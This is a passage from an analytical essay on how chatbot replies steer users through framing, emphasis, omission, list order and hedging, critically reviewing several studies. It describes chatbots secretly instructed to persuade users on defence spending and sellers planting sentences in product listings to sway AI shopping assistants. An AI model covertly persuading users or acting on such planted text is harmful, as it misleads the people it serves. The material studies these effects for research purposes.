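Or nobody may have chosen the tendency. For example, reviewers may have given slightly higher marks to decisive openings, so the model now mentions surgery first. Hansen and Jespersen's definition of a nudge requires an attempt to influence, so this habit is not a nudge and belongs to none of their four types. If the woman asks what the reply was meant to achieve, there is no answer, and if she concludes that the company is working with surgeons, she is mistaken. De Marco and Douglas observe that even people who understand the effect of a feature of the environment may find it hard to tell whether there is a nudger behind it. This is harder still in chat, where the words on the screen would be the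 same either way.

On Thaler and Sunstein's broader definition, the habit is a nudge even though nobody is doing the nudging. Parmer, in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, similarly defines a nudge as a feature of an environment that enables people's disposition to decide by a particular mental shortcut. Mongin and Cozic (2018), in *Rethinking nudge*, object that using one word for both an underlying cause and somebody's use of it invites confusion, and they are right where blame is at issue. But the broad definition keeps attention on the effect, which is what the patient has to deal with. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, also focus on the effect. They quote an account on which manipulation is intentional, but then define manipulative AI outputs by how they are likely to work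 on people, without mentioning intention. The four levels of visibility can be used in the same way. A tendency nobody chose may be visible by comparison or in aggregate, and a user who detects it can allow for it without deciding whether anybody intended it.

### When everybody gets a different design

Thaler and Sunstein's cafeteria example assumes that all diners see the same counter. In 2017 the legal scholar Karen Yeung introduced the word "hypernudge" for influence that can differ from person to person. She contrasted static nudges, such as placing salad in front of the lasagne, with software that uses data about people to shape the options and information they see, and keeps revising these as more data arrives. Yeung was writing about big data, before today's chatbots, but a chatbot with a memory fits her description fairly well. El-Sayed and colleagues add that a chatbot can adjust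 in real time to what a user writes, and that over a long exchange it can persuade in steps too small to notice. They also point out that there are too many conversations for people to review.

Adaptation makes an influence harder to detect mainly because people no longer see the same thing. If a customer notices that the cafeteria has moved the fruit, the person behind her in the queue can look and agree or disagree. Bovens's watchful person can raise the alarm because other people can check what she says. Suppose the woman shows her reply to a friend with the same complaint, whose own reply opened with physiotherapy. They cannot tell whether the replies differ because of how they worded their questions, the chatbot's stored notes or chance. Nor do they know whether the difference is a fault, since a runner and a retired teacher perhaps should get different advice.

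Learning from experience also becomes harder. Drivers learn where the painted pothole is because it stays in one place. The registry that Ivanković and Engelen recommend also depends on stability. They acknowledge that nudges should take fairly fixed forms if people are to recognise them from a description. An entry such as "discusses surgery first with users who seem impatient" would be of little use to a user who does not know how impatient she seems.

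The woman may still be able to detect some influence if the software lets her switch its memory off. She can then ask again and see whether the advice changes, which would reveal the effect of the stored notes if the change is larger than the random variation between answers. Researchers can detect more by sending the same question from many accounts, but new accounts have no history, and the influence may depend on one. To find out whether the chatbot favours surgery for people who have told it that they run marathons, researchers would need runners willing to share their conversations, or a company willing to count the recommendations itself.

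## Framing: wording, emphasis and what is left out

The invented reply about the knee describes the operation by its success rate, emphasizes how hard physiotherapy is, and gives a figure for the operation but none for physiotherapy. People call all three framing, but the woman would need something different to correct each one. She can get the failure rate by subtracting the success rate from 100%. To correct the emphasis and the omission, she has to know or find out something the reply doesn't include.

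Researchers also use the word "framing" loosely. *Framing Matters* (2026) defines framing effects as changes in judgement caused by presentation when the underlying facts stay the same, and argues that work on language models tends to confuse them with persuasion or changes in the facts. It helps to distinguish three techniques by name. Equivalent wording states the same fact in different words, so a reader can work out either version from the other. Emphasis gives one value or consideration more weight than the rest. Omission leaves out something relevant that the reader can't work out from what remains.

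### Ninety survive, ten die

Hansen's standard example of a non-transparent nudge, in a 2013 article for Policy Options, is a doctor presenting a treatment. She talks about the 90 patients in 100 who will survive if she wants the patient to accept it, or the 10 who will die if she wants him to refuse.

Almost any adult told that 90 of 100 patients survive can work out that 10 die. The doctor has concealed no fact about the treatment, so if a chatbot framed the risk this way, the influence would be visible in its reply. This is consistent with Hansen's verdict that the framing is non-transparent, because Hansen and Jespersen ask whether the nudge itself can be expected to reveal its means and intention. Nothing about "90 survive" prompts anyone to subtract, and a patient who does subtract still has to realise that the choice of number affects people's decisions, and then guess that the doctor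 chose it for that reason.

For most readers, equivalent wording is therefore a non-transparent reflective nudge, though a borderline one. It is also the easiest kind of framing to correct.

A patient can work out the unstated half of a statistic by subtraction only if the two outcomes cover every case, as surviving and dying do. If she reads that "about 80 in 100 people have less pain", she knows that 20 don't, but not how many of them are worse off than before. It could be 2 or 15, and she might decide differently in each case. A reply that physiotherapy "halves the risk" of needing surgery leaves out the starting risk, so the risk could fall from 40 in 100 to 20 or from 2 in 100 to 1. Both replies omit information, even though they may seem to differ from fuller ones only in wording.

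Both versions of the doctor's sentence also leave out the survival rate without treatment. If 90 in 100 people survive with the treatment and 89 without it, both versions are misleading.

*Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (Pilli and Nallur, 2026) tested whether classic framing problems still shift people's choices when a chatbot presents them. In one, an accident has stranded 100 people in a tunnel, and the participant has to choose a rescue plan. Plan A has a certain result, described to some participants as 25 people saved and to others as 75 people dead. Plan B offers a one-in-four chance of saving everybody and a three-in-four chance of saving nobody. People usually choose the certain plan more often when its result is described as people saved rather than deaths. Another problem gave the distances to two restaurants in either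 miles or minutes by bus, along with the bus's speed so that participants could convert between the two.

Before the problem, the chatbot held either an easy or a demanding conversation with each participant. In the easy one, it asked yes-or-no questions on a subject such as music. In the demanding one, participants compared four musicians by their shows, pay and ratings, and had to remember the details of the fourth. Each musician was described in terms of the earlier ones.

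Pilli and Nallur measured the results with Cohen's h, which compares two percentages. An h of 0.2, about the difference between 50% and 60%, is conventionally small, and 0.8 is large. After the easy conversation, the tunnel problem produced an h of 0.21, which could well be chance (p = 0.39). After the demanding one, it produced 0.73 (p = 0.001), about the difference between 50% and 83%. Miles and minutes made no reliable difference in either case.

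Pilli and Nallur conclude that mental effort makes people more susceptible to framing, though their test of that claim is weaker than it looks. About 44 people saw each combination of wording and conversation in the tunnel problem, but the published margins of error fit groups of 177, the total number who answered the problem. With margins suited to groups of 44, the difference in framing effect between the easy and demanding conversations has a z-score of about 1.8 rather than the reported 3.5, just short of the usual threshold of 1.96. The large framing effect after the demanding conversation still stands, and it is a reason for concern about people who ask for advice at the end of a long, tiring exchange. However, the researchers wrote the wordings, so the experiment doesn't show how often chatbots produce lopsided ones unprompted.

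Positive wording can also be informative. A doctor who describes an operation by how many patients survive may be signalling that she thinks the odds are good. The same wording from a chatbot is weaker evidence, because it may be only a trained behaviour and not reflect any judgement about the patient's operation.

### Arguing from one value

Emphasis is harder to pin down because readers can't calculate the other version from the one they are given. An article on the military budget could stress deficits, jobs or national security and be accurate each time.

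Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, tried to measure how a chatbot's appeal to a particular value affects people's views. They recruited 514 adults in the United States in 2024, of whom 336 finished. Participants rated defence spending from 1 (substantially decrease) to 8 (substantially increase), exchanged at least six messages with one of three chatbots, then rated it again. The neutral chatbot had instructions to ask balanced questions. Of the other two, one had instructions to persuade people to support a lower budget and the other a higher one, both by appealing to fiscal conservatism (the wish for restrained spending and small deficits) without naming it. According to Wise and colleagues, all three chatbots gave the same accurate facts.

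Support for spending fell by an average of 0.44 points among people who talked to the "decrease" chatbot and 0.25 among those who talked to the neutral one, but rose by 0.18 among those who talked to the "increase" one. The difference in change between the "increase" and neutral groups was 0.43 points (p = 0.009), or roughly 0.4 standard deviations, a modest effect. The difference between the "decrease" and neutral groups was only 0.19 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.41). Wise and colleagues write that both persuasive chatbots moved people significantly compared with the neutral one, but their figures support this only for the "increase" chatbot. The chatbot people talked to accounts for about 5% of the variation in how much their support changed.

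Wise and colleagues also report a backfire effect, in which people whose values clashed with the chatbot's case became more attached to their original view. By their count, this happened to 12 of 35 conservatives who talked to the "decrease" chatbot and 32 of 62 liberals who talked to the "increase" chatbot. The table shows how many people in each group changed their rating.

| | "Decrease" chatbot | Neutral chatbot | "Increase" chatbot |
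| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conservatives | 12 raised, 8 lowered (of 35) | 9 raised, 6 lowered (of 35) | 16 raised, 4 lowered (of 33) |
| Moderates | 3 raised, 8 lowered (of 18) | 6 raised, 2 lowered (of 19) | 8 raised, 6 lowered (of 20) |
| Liberals | 5 raised, 16 lowered (of 46) | 9 raised, 9 lowered (of 68) | 23 raised, 7 lowered (of 62) |

Wise and colleagues include the 32 liberals who did not change their rating because they argued fiercely and restated their position. But only 7 of the 62 liberals (11%) lowered their rating, compared with 13% of liberals who talked to the neutral chatbot, and 23 raised it, as the chatbot was meant to make them do. Many liberals started near the bottom of the scale and had little room to go lower, so the ratings could have missed a backfire among them. Among conservatives, 12 raised their rating after talking to the "decrease" chatbot and 9 did so after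 talking to the neutral one, a difference too small to mean much. Some participants clearly hardened their tone, but the ratings give hardly any evidence of backfire.

The experiment also does not isolate emphasis. Wise and colleagues set out to test whether "framing alone" is enough, but they told both persuasive chatbots to "persuasively convince the user". The chatbots could therefore argue, insist and answer objections as well as choose a value to stress. *Framing Matters* criticises this confusion of framing with persuasion. The experiment covered one topic and one short conversation, and Wise and colleagues measured opinions straight afterwards. They recruited only people who already had a basic knowledge of AI.

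They deliberately drew no attention to the framing, and at the end they told participants only that the study was about how people respond to the actions of others. They suggest that the value cues stayed "largely invisible", but they did not measure this and report no question about whether participants noticed the framing. The transcripts suggest that some people at least saw which side the chatbot was on, including a liberal who told it "YOU ARE Totally WRONG!!" However, it is easier to notice that a chatbot favours a bigger army than that somebody instructed it to appeal to thrift.

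Emphasis is reflective because it works through the reader's reasoning. A participant who had just discussed deficits for six messages would weigh the budget with deficits in mind. Whether the emphasis is transparent depends on how the company presents it. If a reply began "Looking only at the cost", any reader could see its focus and allow for it. Hidden instructions like those in the experiment make the emphasis non-transparent. A careful reader might notice that every message comes back to money, but she would need to compare a second reply to find out what a different emphasis would have brought up.

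### Isn't emphasis just how people talk?

Many people would object to calling this manipulation. No one accuses a friend who has had knee surgery of nudging when she talks mainly about climbing stairs. Nobody can answer a question without deciding what matters most, and a reply that gave twenty considerations equal weight would be worse.

Hansen and Jespersen would agree with much of this, since they count only deliberate attempts to influence people as nudges. Perhaps most of the emphasis in chatbots' replies comes from training and so falls outside their four types.

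But the objection applies only to emphasis that answers the person's question. In the experiment by Wise and colleagues, the instructions set the conclusion before anyone typed anything, and the value was chosen to suit it. One way to tell the two kinds apart is to see whether the emphasis changes with the facts about the person. If the woman adds that she can't take six weeks off work, a helpful reply will say more about recovery after surgery. A chatbot whose operator wants to sell operations would have a reason to keep returning to the success rate. She can check by asking again with the new detail.

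A widely used model's habitual emphasis affects everyone who asks it, and the same person encounters it repeatedly, whereas a friend's emphasis reaches fewer people and other friends will stress other things.

Ordinary rhetoric may do the most harm when it supports a false claim. *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) reports 2,400 judgements by people who read claims in several styles, such as an emotional one or one that appealed to prestige. How often they accepted false claims varied with the style (p = 0.038), but their acceptance of true claims did not vary reliably (p = 0.23). This is weak evidence, because the result for false claims is only just significant. People who said they knew the topic well were more confident but worse at rejecting false claims, so feeling familiar with a topic may not protect them much.

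### What the reply never mentions

Readers can notice some omissions from the reply alone. The knee reply gives a number for the operation but none for physiotherapy, and a careful reader could notice that a number is missing without knowing what it is. A reader could also notice that only one option has a caveat. But if the reply left out a third treatment, such as an injection, nothing on the screen would show that anything was missing.

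Omitting a treatment is also hard to fit within the definition of a nudge, which has to leave people's options open. A patient who doesn't know an injection could treat her is still free to ask her surgeon for one, so nobody has removed the option, but she can't consider it.

Deliberate omission is much more clearly a non-transparent reflective nudge than a choice between equivalent wordings is. Reading more carefully won't reveal the missing premise, because readers can't derive it from the others.

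In part of their experiment, Pilli and Nallur asked people whether they would travel ten miles by car or by public transport, and gave some of them a note about how much carbon dioxide commuters save by leaving the car at home. They call this goal framing, but it tests omission, because the people without the note lacked that information. The note made a difference after the demanding conversation (h = 0.57, p = 0.014) but not reliably after the easy one. However, the note wrongly equated a saving of 9 kg a day with more than 21,700 kg a year, when the yearly total is about 3,300 kg at most, so the result shows the effect of a mistaken figure as much as of a true one.

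Chatbots leave things out most routinely when they summarize, since any summary has to omit something. Matthew Shu, Daniel Karell and colleagues had 1,912 people read about two historical events, one of them the Seattle General Strike of 1919, either on Wikipedia or in summaries by an OpenAI model. The model's default summaries left readers with more liberal opinions than Wikipedia did. The information was accurate and nobody had told the model to persuade anyone, according to AlphaGalileo's *AI’s hidden bias*, in which Karell calls the effects modest but says they could compound in people who use chatbots often. In PsyPost's *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*, he says the likely explanation is that the events were unfamiliar, and he thinks well-known ones such as the attacks of September 11 would probably have shown no effect.

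That is what one would expect of omission, because a reader who has never heard of the strike can't tell what the summary lacks, just as the woman can't tell which treatments are missing. But the comparison with Wikipedia doesn't separate what the summaries left out from what they emphasised, so the effect could come from either. There is no evidence that anyone chose this slant, so it seems to be a trained behaviour rather than a nudge, though it still changed opinions.

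UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* reports that customers were 32% more likely to buy a product after reading a chatbot's summary of a review than after reading the original. The university's researchers attribute this to positive framing added by the models. A summary can become more positive by dropping or softening a complaint, and a shopper who reads only the summary won't know that this happened.

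### Asking for the opposite case

Users can test for each of these influences by asking for the opposite case, though the question should differ.

To see the same figure in equivalent wording, the woman can ask how many people in 100 do *not* have less pain after the operation. The answer should be 20. She can also ask how many are worse off, which she can't work out from the original figure. To test the emphasis, she can ask in a new conversation for the strongest case for trying physiotherapy first, then look for considerations that the original reply left out or barely mentioned. To find an omission, she has to ask about things the reply gave her no reason to think of. Questions like "What other treatments are there?" and "How many people have less pain after a year of physiotherapy?" are useful for almost any medical choice.

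A chatbot's answer is likely to lean the way the user words the question, because models are sensitive to wording. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment that gave models a choice in two logically equivalent versions and collected 1,640 responses to each. The models picked option B in 4.3% of responses to one version and 68.8% to the other. The size of the gap may depend on the prompts and models used.

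Letting a model look things up may not solve this. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026), models could open cards with more information before choosing between a safe option and a gamble. The wording still swayed them in 10 of 18 combinations of model and number of cards. The gap between the gain and loss versions fell within the researchers' threshold of 10 percentage points in only 2, and the other 6 were inconclusive. The paper also cites a 2026 finding that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were largely insensitive to such wording, so newer chatbots may do better.

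If the woman asks why she should avoid the operation, an enthusiastic answer is little evidence about whether the first reply was slanted, because her question invited enthusiasm. The considerations in the answer are more useful. If it mentions that some people need a second operation, she has learned something that the first reply left out, and she can ask her surgeon whether it is true.

Asking again won't help if the omission comes from the chatbot's instructions. If the chain of clinics had told its chatbot never to discuss treatments it doesn't sell, every new conversation would leave out the injection, and she would have to learn about it from her surgeon, a leaflet or another company's chatbot.

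## Ordering: what comes first and how much space it gets

The woman with the painful knee can see that the reply discusses the operation before physiotherapy, whereas a missing treatment would be hidden from her. But she can't see why the operation comes first. The order might reflect a judgement about what suits most patients, or it might just copy the order in her question.

### Why position matters

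The simplest reason order matters is that some readers get tired, or think they have their answer, and stop before the end, so more people read the first item than the last.

Readers may also think of more reasons to choose the option they read about first. Johnson and Miles (2011), in *Order Effects of Ballot Position without Information-Induced Confirmatory Bias*, describe the political psychologist Jon Krosnick's explanation that voters who know little about the candidates think of more arguments for the names near the top of the list. Similarly, a patient who reads about surgery first may imagine walking without pain, and already have a reason to choose surgery by the time she reads about physiotherapy.

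In 1946, the psychologist Solomon Asch showed people descriptions that listed the same adjectives in different orders. People formed a better impression when the good qualities came first. *On Psychology of AI* (2025) tried a version of this on chatbots, asking them to choose between two candidates whose identical qualities were listed in different orders. Claude declined every time, replying that it could not meaningfully distinguish between them. A patient reading a chatbot's answer sees only one version, so she cannot make this comparison.

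Numbers strengthen the effect of position. Readers usually take a numbered list as a ranking, even if the numbers are only there to separate the items. The first figure in a reply can also act as an anchor that pulls later judgements towards it. Hansen and Jespersen class this kind of anchoring as a non-transparent reflective nudge, and give the example of people whose willingness to pay for chocolate depended on their social security number. If a chatbot mentions a £15,000 operation before a £9,000 one, the second will probably look cheap.

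Length probably influences readers much as position does. A treatment that gets a paragraph looks more important than one that gets a line, and a paragraph has room for more reasons. The knee reply gives each treatment one sentence of about the same length, but the sentence on physiotherapy ends by returning to the operation. A reader who looks for such an imbalance can easily see it, but she can't easily tell whether one treatment needs more explaining.

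Putting an item first doesn't always make people more likely to choose it. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports that people answering multiple-choice questions with the options in random order picked the first only 20.9% of the time, when chance would give 25%. Position did affect people's choices from a longer list. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) reports that when people and AI models chose from 48 songs in random order, the people's choices depended more on position than those of most of the models. The difference may arise because people taking a test have a reason to read all four answers, while few people will try all 48 songs.

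### From ten links to one answer

Researchers first studied online position effects in search engines. In 2005 Thorsten Joachims and colleagues tracked the eyes of students searching Google and secretly swapped the top two results for some of them. Those students still clicked the result in first place more often than the one in second. In 2008 Nick Craswell and colleagues compared several explanations for this pattern. The explanation that people read down the page and stop at the first result that seems good enough fit the top few results best.

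Those users had ten links to choose from. In 2024 Google introduced AI Overviews, which are AI-written summaries at the top of many search pages (*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, 2026). Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (*Measuring Google AI Overviews*, 2026) sent Google 55,393 trending queries in March and April 2026. An overview appeared for 13.7% of all the queries and for 64.7% of those phrased as questions. In *Can You Tell Me?* (2026), people used different search tools to answer health questions, and they gave fewer correct answers when the overview was wrong.

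That shows people relying on a prominent answer, but it doesn't separate the effect of its position from the effect of its content. *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) separated the two in an experiment with 278 people in the United States. Participants imagined buying a product, such as a camera or a dog leash, for a friend. They saw the seller's description, then either an AI summary of customer reviews or four of the reviews, and finally whichever they hadn't yet seen. After each step they rated the product on a five-point scale. The summaries came from Amazon, and the researchers made a positive and a negative version of each by reversing its judgements.

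The summary shifted people's opinion of the product by about 0.9 points in its own direction when it came before the reviews, but by only about 0.4 points when it came after them. The reviews had about the same influence in either position. According to the researchers' model, a negative summary placed first lowered opinions by about 1.5 points, while a positive one raised them by only about 0.3, perhaps because the seller's description had already given people a good opinion of the product.

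Participants also tended to underestimate the summaries' influence. They ranked the summary as more helpful than the reviews in 15.6% of cases, but it influenced them more than the reviews did in about 27%. The reversed summaries were more one-sided than Amazon's real ones, and participants spent no money, so the size of the effect may not carry over to real purchases.

The woman with the knee problem is in a worse position than these shoppers because they always saw the reviews eventually, while she may see only the reply.

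### Where an order comes from

Some ordering rules are harmless, such as listing hotels by price, listing treatments alphabetically, or following the order in the user's question. Others come from training. Companies often train a chatbot using a reward model, a second model that scores replies in place of human reviewers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that strong reward models favour some answers because of their position in a list, and warned that training could pass this bias on to the chatbot.

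The order of the material the chatbot reads can also matter. *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026) gave models lists of five hotels and found that they recommended a hotel in second place 2.1 percentage points less often than one in first place, and a hotel in fifth place 3.7 points less often. Position had little effect on most models, but for Gemini 2.0 Flash the advantage of first place was about 26 points. That model may recommend a hotel to a user because a booking site listed it first.

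Other tests also find large differences between models and tasks. In *PerSo* (2026), 12 of 15 models chose the first of two options 45% to 58% of the time, and the other three leaned towards the second. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) re-examined experiments in which models chose between two texts, and found that order alone decided the choice for 8% to 84% of the items, with a median of 40%. These results don't show that chatbots in general favour whatever they read first. The tests also measure how models react to the order of their input, which may not match how they order their own answers.

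Ordering a list of treatments to steer a patient is a non-transparent reflective nudge if she weighs the options without realising that the order is meant to influence her. Labelling the list "cheapest first" would make the nudge transparent, as long as the label was true.

### Seven replies out of ten

Suppose treatments A and B are equally good for a patient. A fair assistant would put A first in half of its replies, but the patient's assistant does so in 70%. How many replies would the patient need to see to detect this bias?

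She can learn almost nothing from one reply. The biased assistant puts A first with probability 0.7 and a fair one with probability 0.5, so A coming first is 1.4 times as likely with the biased assistant. If she thought the two equally likely beforehand, seeing A first should raise the chance she gives to the assistant being biased from 50% to 58%.

Five replies, each in a new conversation, help only if she is lucky.

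| Replies out of five with A first | Probability if the assistant is fair | Probability if it puts A first 70% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 2 or fewer | 0.50 | 0.16 |

Five in a row with A first would be good evidence of bias, because that run is more than five times as likely with the biased assistant as with the unbiased one. But even the biased assistant produces it only about one time in six. Three out of five is a common result and is equally likely with either assistant.

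A researcher would decide in advance how often she is willing to be wrong. By the usual conventions, she accepts a 5% chance of accusing a fair assistant and wants an 80% chance of catching this biased one. The number of replies she needs is then approximately

n = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.7 × 0.3)) / (0.7 − 0.5)]² ≈ 47

The 1.96 comes from the 5% and the 0.84 from the 80%. The square roots measure how much the results of a fair and a biased assistant vary by chance, and the denominator is the size of the bias. With 47 replies, she would conclude that the assistant favours A if A came first in 31 or more.

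If the chatbot stored no notes about them, 47 patients could share the work by asking the same question and pooling the replies.

AI search adds another source of variation. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) cites a finding that, for 33% of repeated queries, Google showed an AI Overview sometimes but not always.

### What if A is better?

The calculation assumes that A and B are equally good. If A is better for most patients, a good assistant should put it first more than half the time, and 70% might be too low. The same count would then no longer be evidence of bias.

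Position effects are hard to measure when the options are not in random order. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity* also reports a test in which the correct answer was always the first of four options. People picked it 38.2% of the time, which the paper treats as evidence of position bias, but people who knew some of the answers would have picked it more often than chance anyway. *Designing Recommendation Exposure and Favorite Lists* (2026) studied a platform for short-term jobs, where users were about 10 percentage points less likely to save the job in 16th place than the one in first. The platform had not ordered the jobs at random, so the top jobs may have been more attractive, and the paper warns against reading the difference as an effect of position.

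Researchers can avoid the problem by making the options equal. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026), an audit of AI shopping assistants, used pairs of products with the same price, rating and specifications. The woman can't do that with an operation and a course of exercises. She would have to know from good medical evidence that they were equally suitable for her, and then she would have little need for the chatbot.

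She first asked, "Should I have the operation or try physiotherapy first?" She can start a new conversation and reverse the options: "Should I try physiotherapy or have the operation first?" Her knee and the treatments are the same, so if the recommendation changes, the merits of the treatments can't be the reason. The cause might be the order of the options or the randomness in how the software chooses words, but in either case the first recommendation was not a strong reason to have surgery.

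Reversing the order of two options affects some models much more than others. *The Assistant's Ideal Self* (2026) asked models which of two attributes a future update should improve, then asked again with the order swapped. GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemma 4 31B gave nearly the same answers both times, but for Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.8-27B, the swap changed the winner in almost half of the pairs where the model had a clear preference.

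A researcher would also reverse the order of the question half the time, but she has to look at the two sets of replies separately. If the assistant simply copied the order of the question, the operation would come first in 24 of 48 replies, and the assistant would appear fair when all the replies are counted together. Buecheler and colleagues give the same warning about models that choose between products, since a model that always picks the first one also ends up with an even split.

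If the operation came first in about 70% of replies to both wordings, the order of the options in the question could not explain it. We would need medical evidence to decide whether the assistant was biased or right.

### Why it's always Marriott

A tendency may show in which names keep appearing across lists, rather than in the order of any one list. Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs*, built an audit called ChoiceEval to measure this. They defined nine kinds of customer, such as the budget-conscious and the health-minded. They then used GPT-4o to write 2,070 questions, 23 for each kind of customer on each of 10 topics, which ranged from running shoes to wine regions. In March 2025 they asked GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 each question in a new conversation and extracted the top five recommendations from every reply.

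On average across topics, the name a model recommended most often for a topic appeared in 75.9% of GPT-4o's replies on that topic, 71.2% of Gemini's and 70.3% of DeepSeek's. All three models named Marriott most often among hotel chains, Tesla among electric cars and Samsung among smartphones. GPT-4o included Marriott in 77.2% of its replies about hotels and Samsung in 97.1% of those about phones.

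High percentages like these aren't necessarily a fault, because Samsung makes many of the world's phones and can reasonably appear often in lists of five. The geographic results are more revealing. Although the researchers were asking from Sweden, nine of GPT-4o's ten most frequent suggestions for weekend getaways were American cities, as were all ten of Gemini's. Gemini recommended American cities almost 50 times as often as European ones, and GPT-4o recommended them between five and six times as often. DeepSeek recommended European cities more often.

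The paper overstates the pattern in places. It claims that American names outnumbered others by about 7 to 1 or more in all comparisons for GPT-4o and Gemini, but its figures for electric cars give Gemini a ratio of about 2.4 to 1 over Europe. For smartphones, Asian brands did slightly better than American ones. The benchmarks also don't match the questions well. The paper compares the getaway suggestions with the cities international travellers visit most, eight of which are in Asia, but few people fly to Bangkok for a weekend. The questions were in English, and an English question about a weekend trip may well come from an American. Companies have since replaced all three models.

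Even so, this is a clear example of an influence that is visible in aggregate. A traveller who asks for a hotel and gets five names, including Marriott, has no reason to be suspicious. She would need dozens of replies to see that Marriott is nearly always there, and she would still have to find out whether it deserved to be. How visible the influence is also depends on the user. Someone in Stockholm who asked for a weekend trip and got Asheville, North Carolina, would see at once that something was wrong, but someone in Atlanta wouldn't.

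Rienecker and colleagues think the preferences probably come from the models' training text, much of which is American and in English. They didn't test this, but if they are right, the preferences are a trained behaviour and not a nudge.

### When the seller nudges the assistant

Sometimes the nudger is someone outside the company that runs the chatbot. Assistants increasingly search shops and websites for the user, and the people who write those pages can influence the assistants.

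In *AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges*, Cherep and colleagues (2026) gave language models a decision task adapted from research on people. They tested defaults, suggestions, highlighted information and nudges they had calculated would work well on people. The nudges affected the models' choices far more than people's, sometimes for better and sometimes for worse. Models that reason at length before answering behaved more like people only some of the time. Models are not more sensitive to every kind of influence, since in the song experiment people were more sensitive to position than most models.

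Buecheler and colleagues measured the monetary value of a seller's sentence. They showed a model two equivalent products, added one sentence to the description of one of them, and then raised that product's price until the model recommended it only half the time. They took the price difference as the sentence's value. For GPT-4o, "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers" was worth 12.9%, or about $17 on a $130 pair of headphones. "Recommended by audio experts" was worth 19.8%, and "Only a few left in stock" was worth 1.6%.

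The experiment also gives some evidence about how length affects models, though not people. Adding a neutral factual sentence made GPT-4o choose the product with the longer description almost every time when prices were equal, but the preference disappeared once that product cost about 2% more. The claim about 10,000 customers was still worth a 10.6% higher price against a neutral sentence of the same length, so most of its value came from its content.

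Other models reacted differently. With Claude Sonnet, the expert recommendation was worth only 1.6% and the claim about 10,000 customers 1.8%. In the main tests, GPT-4o chose the first product in 56.3% of trials, and in about 65% where the added sentence made little difference. The researchers point out that the shopping platform, not the seller, controls the advantage of being listed first. They used only six pairs of products in each of two categories and made the models answer with a single word, so the percentages are a rough guide to what happens in a real shop.

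Sellers have a reason to learn these tricks, and *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) shows that text added to a product's listing can move the product up an AI search ranking.

Somebody who shops in person can see the "best-seller" sticker on a pair of headphones and ignore it. If she sends an assistant, it reads the sticker and she gets only the recommendation. The seller intended to influence the sale, so this is a nudge in Hansen and Jespersen's sense, but she may never see the cue that would reveal it. If the assistant repeats that the headphones are a best-seller, she may not realise that the claim came from the seller. She could check the product page herself, but she asked the assistant to save her that work. Salvi and colleagues ran a shopping experiment to test how often people notice a chatbot's steering.

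### Would a random order help?

An official who lays out a ballot paper is a choice architect in Hansen and Jespersen's sense, and has to put some candidate first. *Ballot position and election results* studied Danish national elections with more than 9,000 candidates on almost 100 ballot papers, and found that a candidate's position changed the result. Parmer describes the effect as small but measurable across whole populations. A common remedy is to vary the order, and some American states rotate the names so that each candidate comes first on some ballots.

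A chatbot could also randomize the order in which it lists treatments or hotels. If the company announced this, readers would know that the option listed first wasn't being recommended over the others, and auditors would know that, with two options, each should come first half the time.

Random ordering works for an election but may not work for a patient. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 people ask an assistant about their knees, and that reading about a treatment first tips 5 in every 100 of them towards it. An assistant that puts the operation first 70% of the time tips 35 people towards the operation and 15 towards physiotherapy. A random order would tip 25 each way. Either way, the order sways 50 people. In an election, opposite errors cancel out when the votes are added up, but a patient who has had the wrong treatment isn't helped by someone else's opposite mistake.

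Random order also discards information about which options are better. If one treatment is clearly better, the patient should hear about it first, and a chatbot that shuffled its advice on chest pain would sometimes leave "call an ambulance" until the end. Shuffling is useful when the options are about equally good, or when nobody can justify ranking them.

The economist Martino Banchio gives a different argument for varying the order in an article for Bocconi University about research with colleagues from Stanford and Reddit. An assistant can steer a conversation by choosing which questions to ask and which options to show, but always following the same rule is risky because the user's tastes are unknown. Banchio compares this to a waiter who always recommends the most expensive dish first. Some customers will accept, but others will ignore him from then on. Varying the order of questions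 and recommendations ensures the assistant has at least some effect whatever the user likes.

Banchio's reason for randomising is effectiveness, not fairness to the user. It applies equally to an assistant designed to find her the best restaurant and to one that earns money from advertising. He asks whose interests such assistants serve, and concludes that full transparency has a drawback, because a completely predictable algorithm adapts badly to people.

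A varying order doesn't prove that a chatbot is honest. A company could shuffle its recommendations so that no treatment has an advantage, or vary them because that sells more operations, and the user can't tell which from a single reply. She may also find variation meant to sell harder to detect than a fixed order, since a chatbot that always put the operation first would do the same for her friends, and they could compare replies.

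## Hedging, caveats and prompts to think again

A hedge is easier to notice than the order of a list, because its meaning is plain. The woman with the painful knee reads that she "could try" physiotherapy and that "some people need the operation anyway", so she understands that physiotherapy might fail. She can't tell whether the evidence justifies this doubt, or why the operation's "strong record" is given without a caveat.

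Chatbots add doubt to their advice in several ways, and a user would have to check each one differently.

| Kind | Example | How a user could check it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Word of uncertainty | "Physiotherapy will probably help" | Find out how often answers containing "probably" turn out to be right |
| General disclaimer | "This chatbot can make mistakes" | Nothing to check, since it appears with every answer |
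| Caveat on one option | "Some people need the operation anyway" | Look for an equivalent caveat on the other option |
| Prompt to think again | "What matters most to you here?" | Give a different answer and see whether the advice changes |

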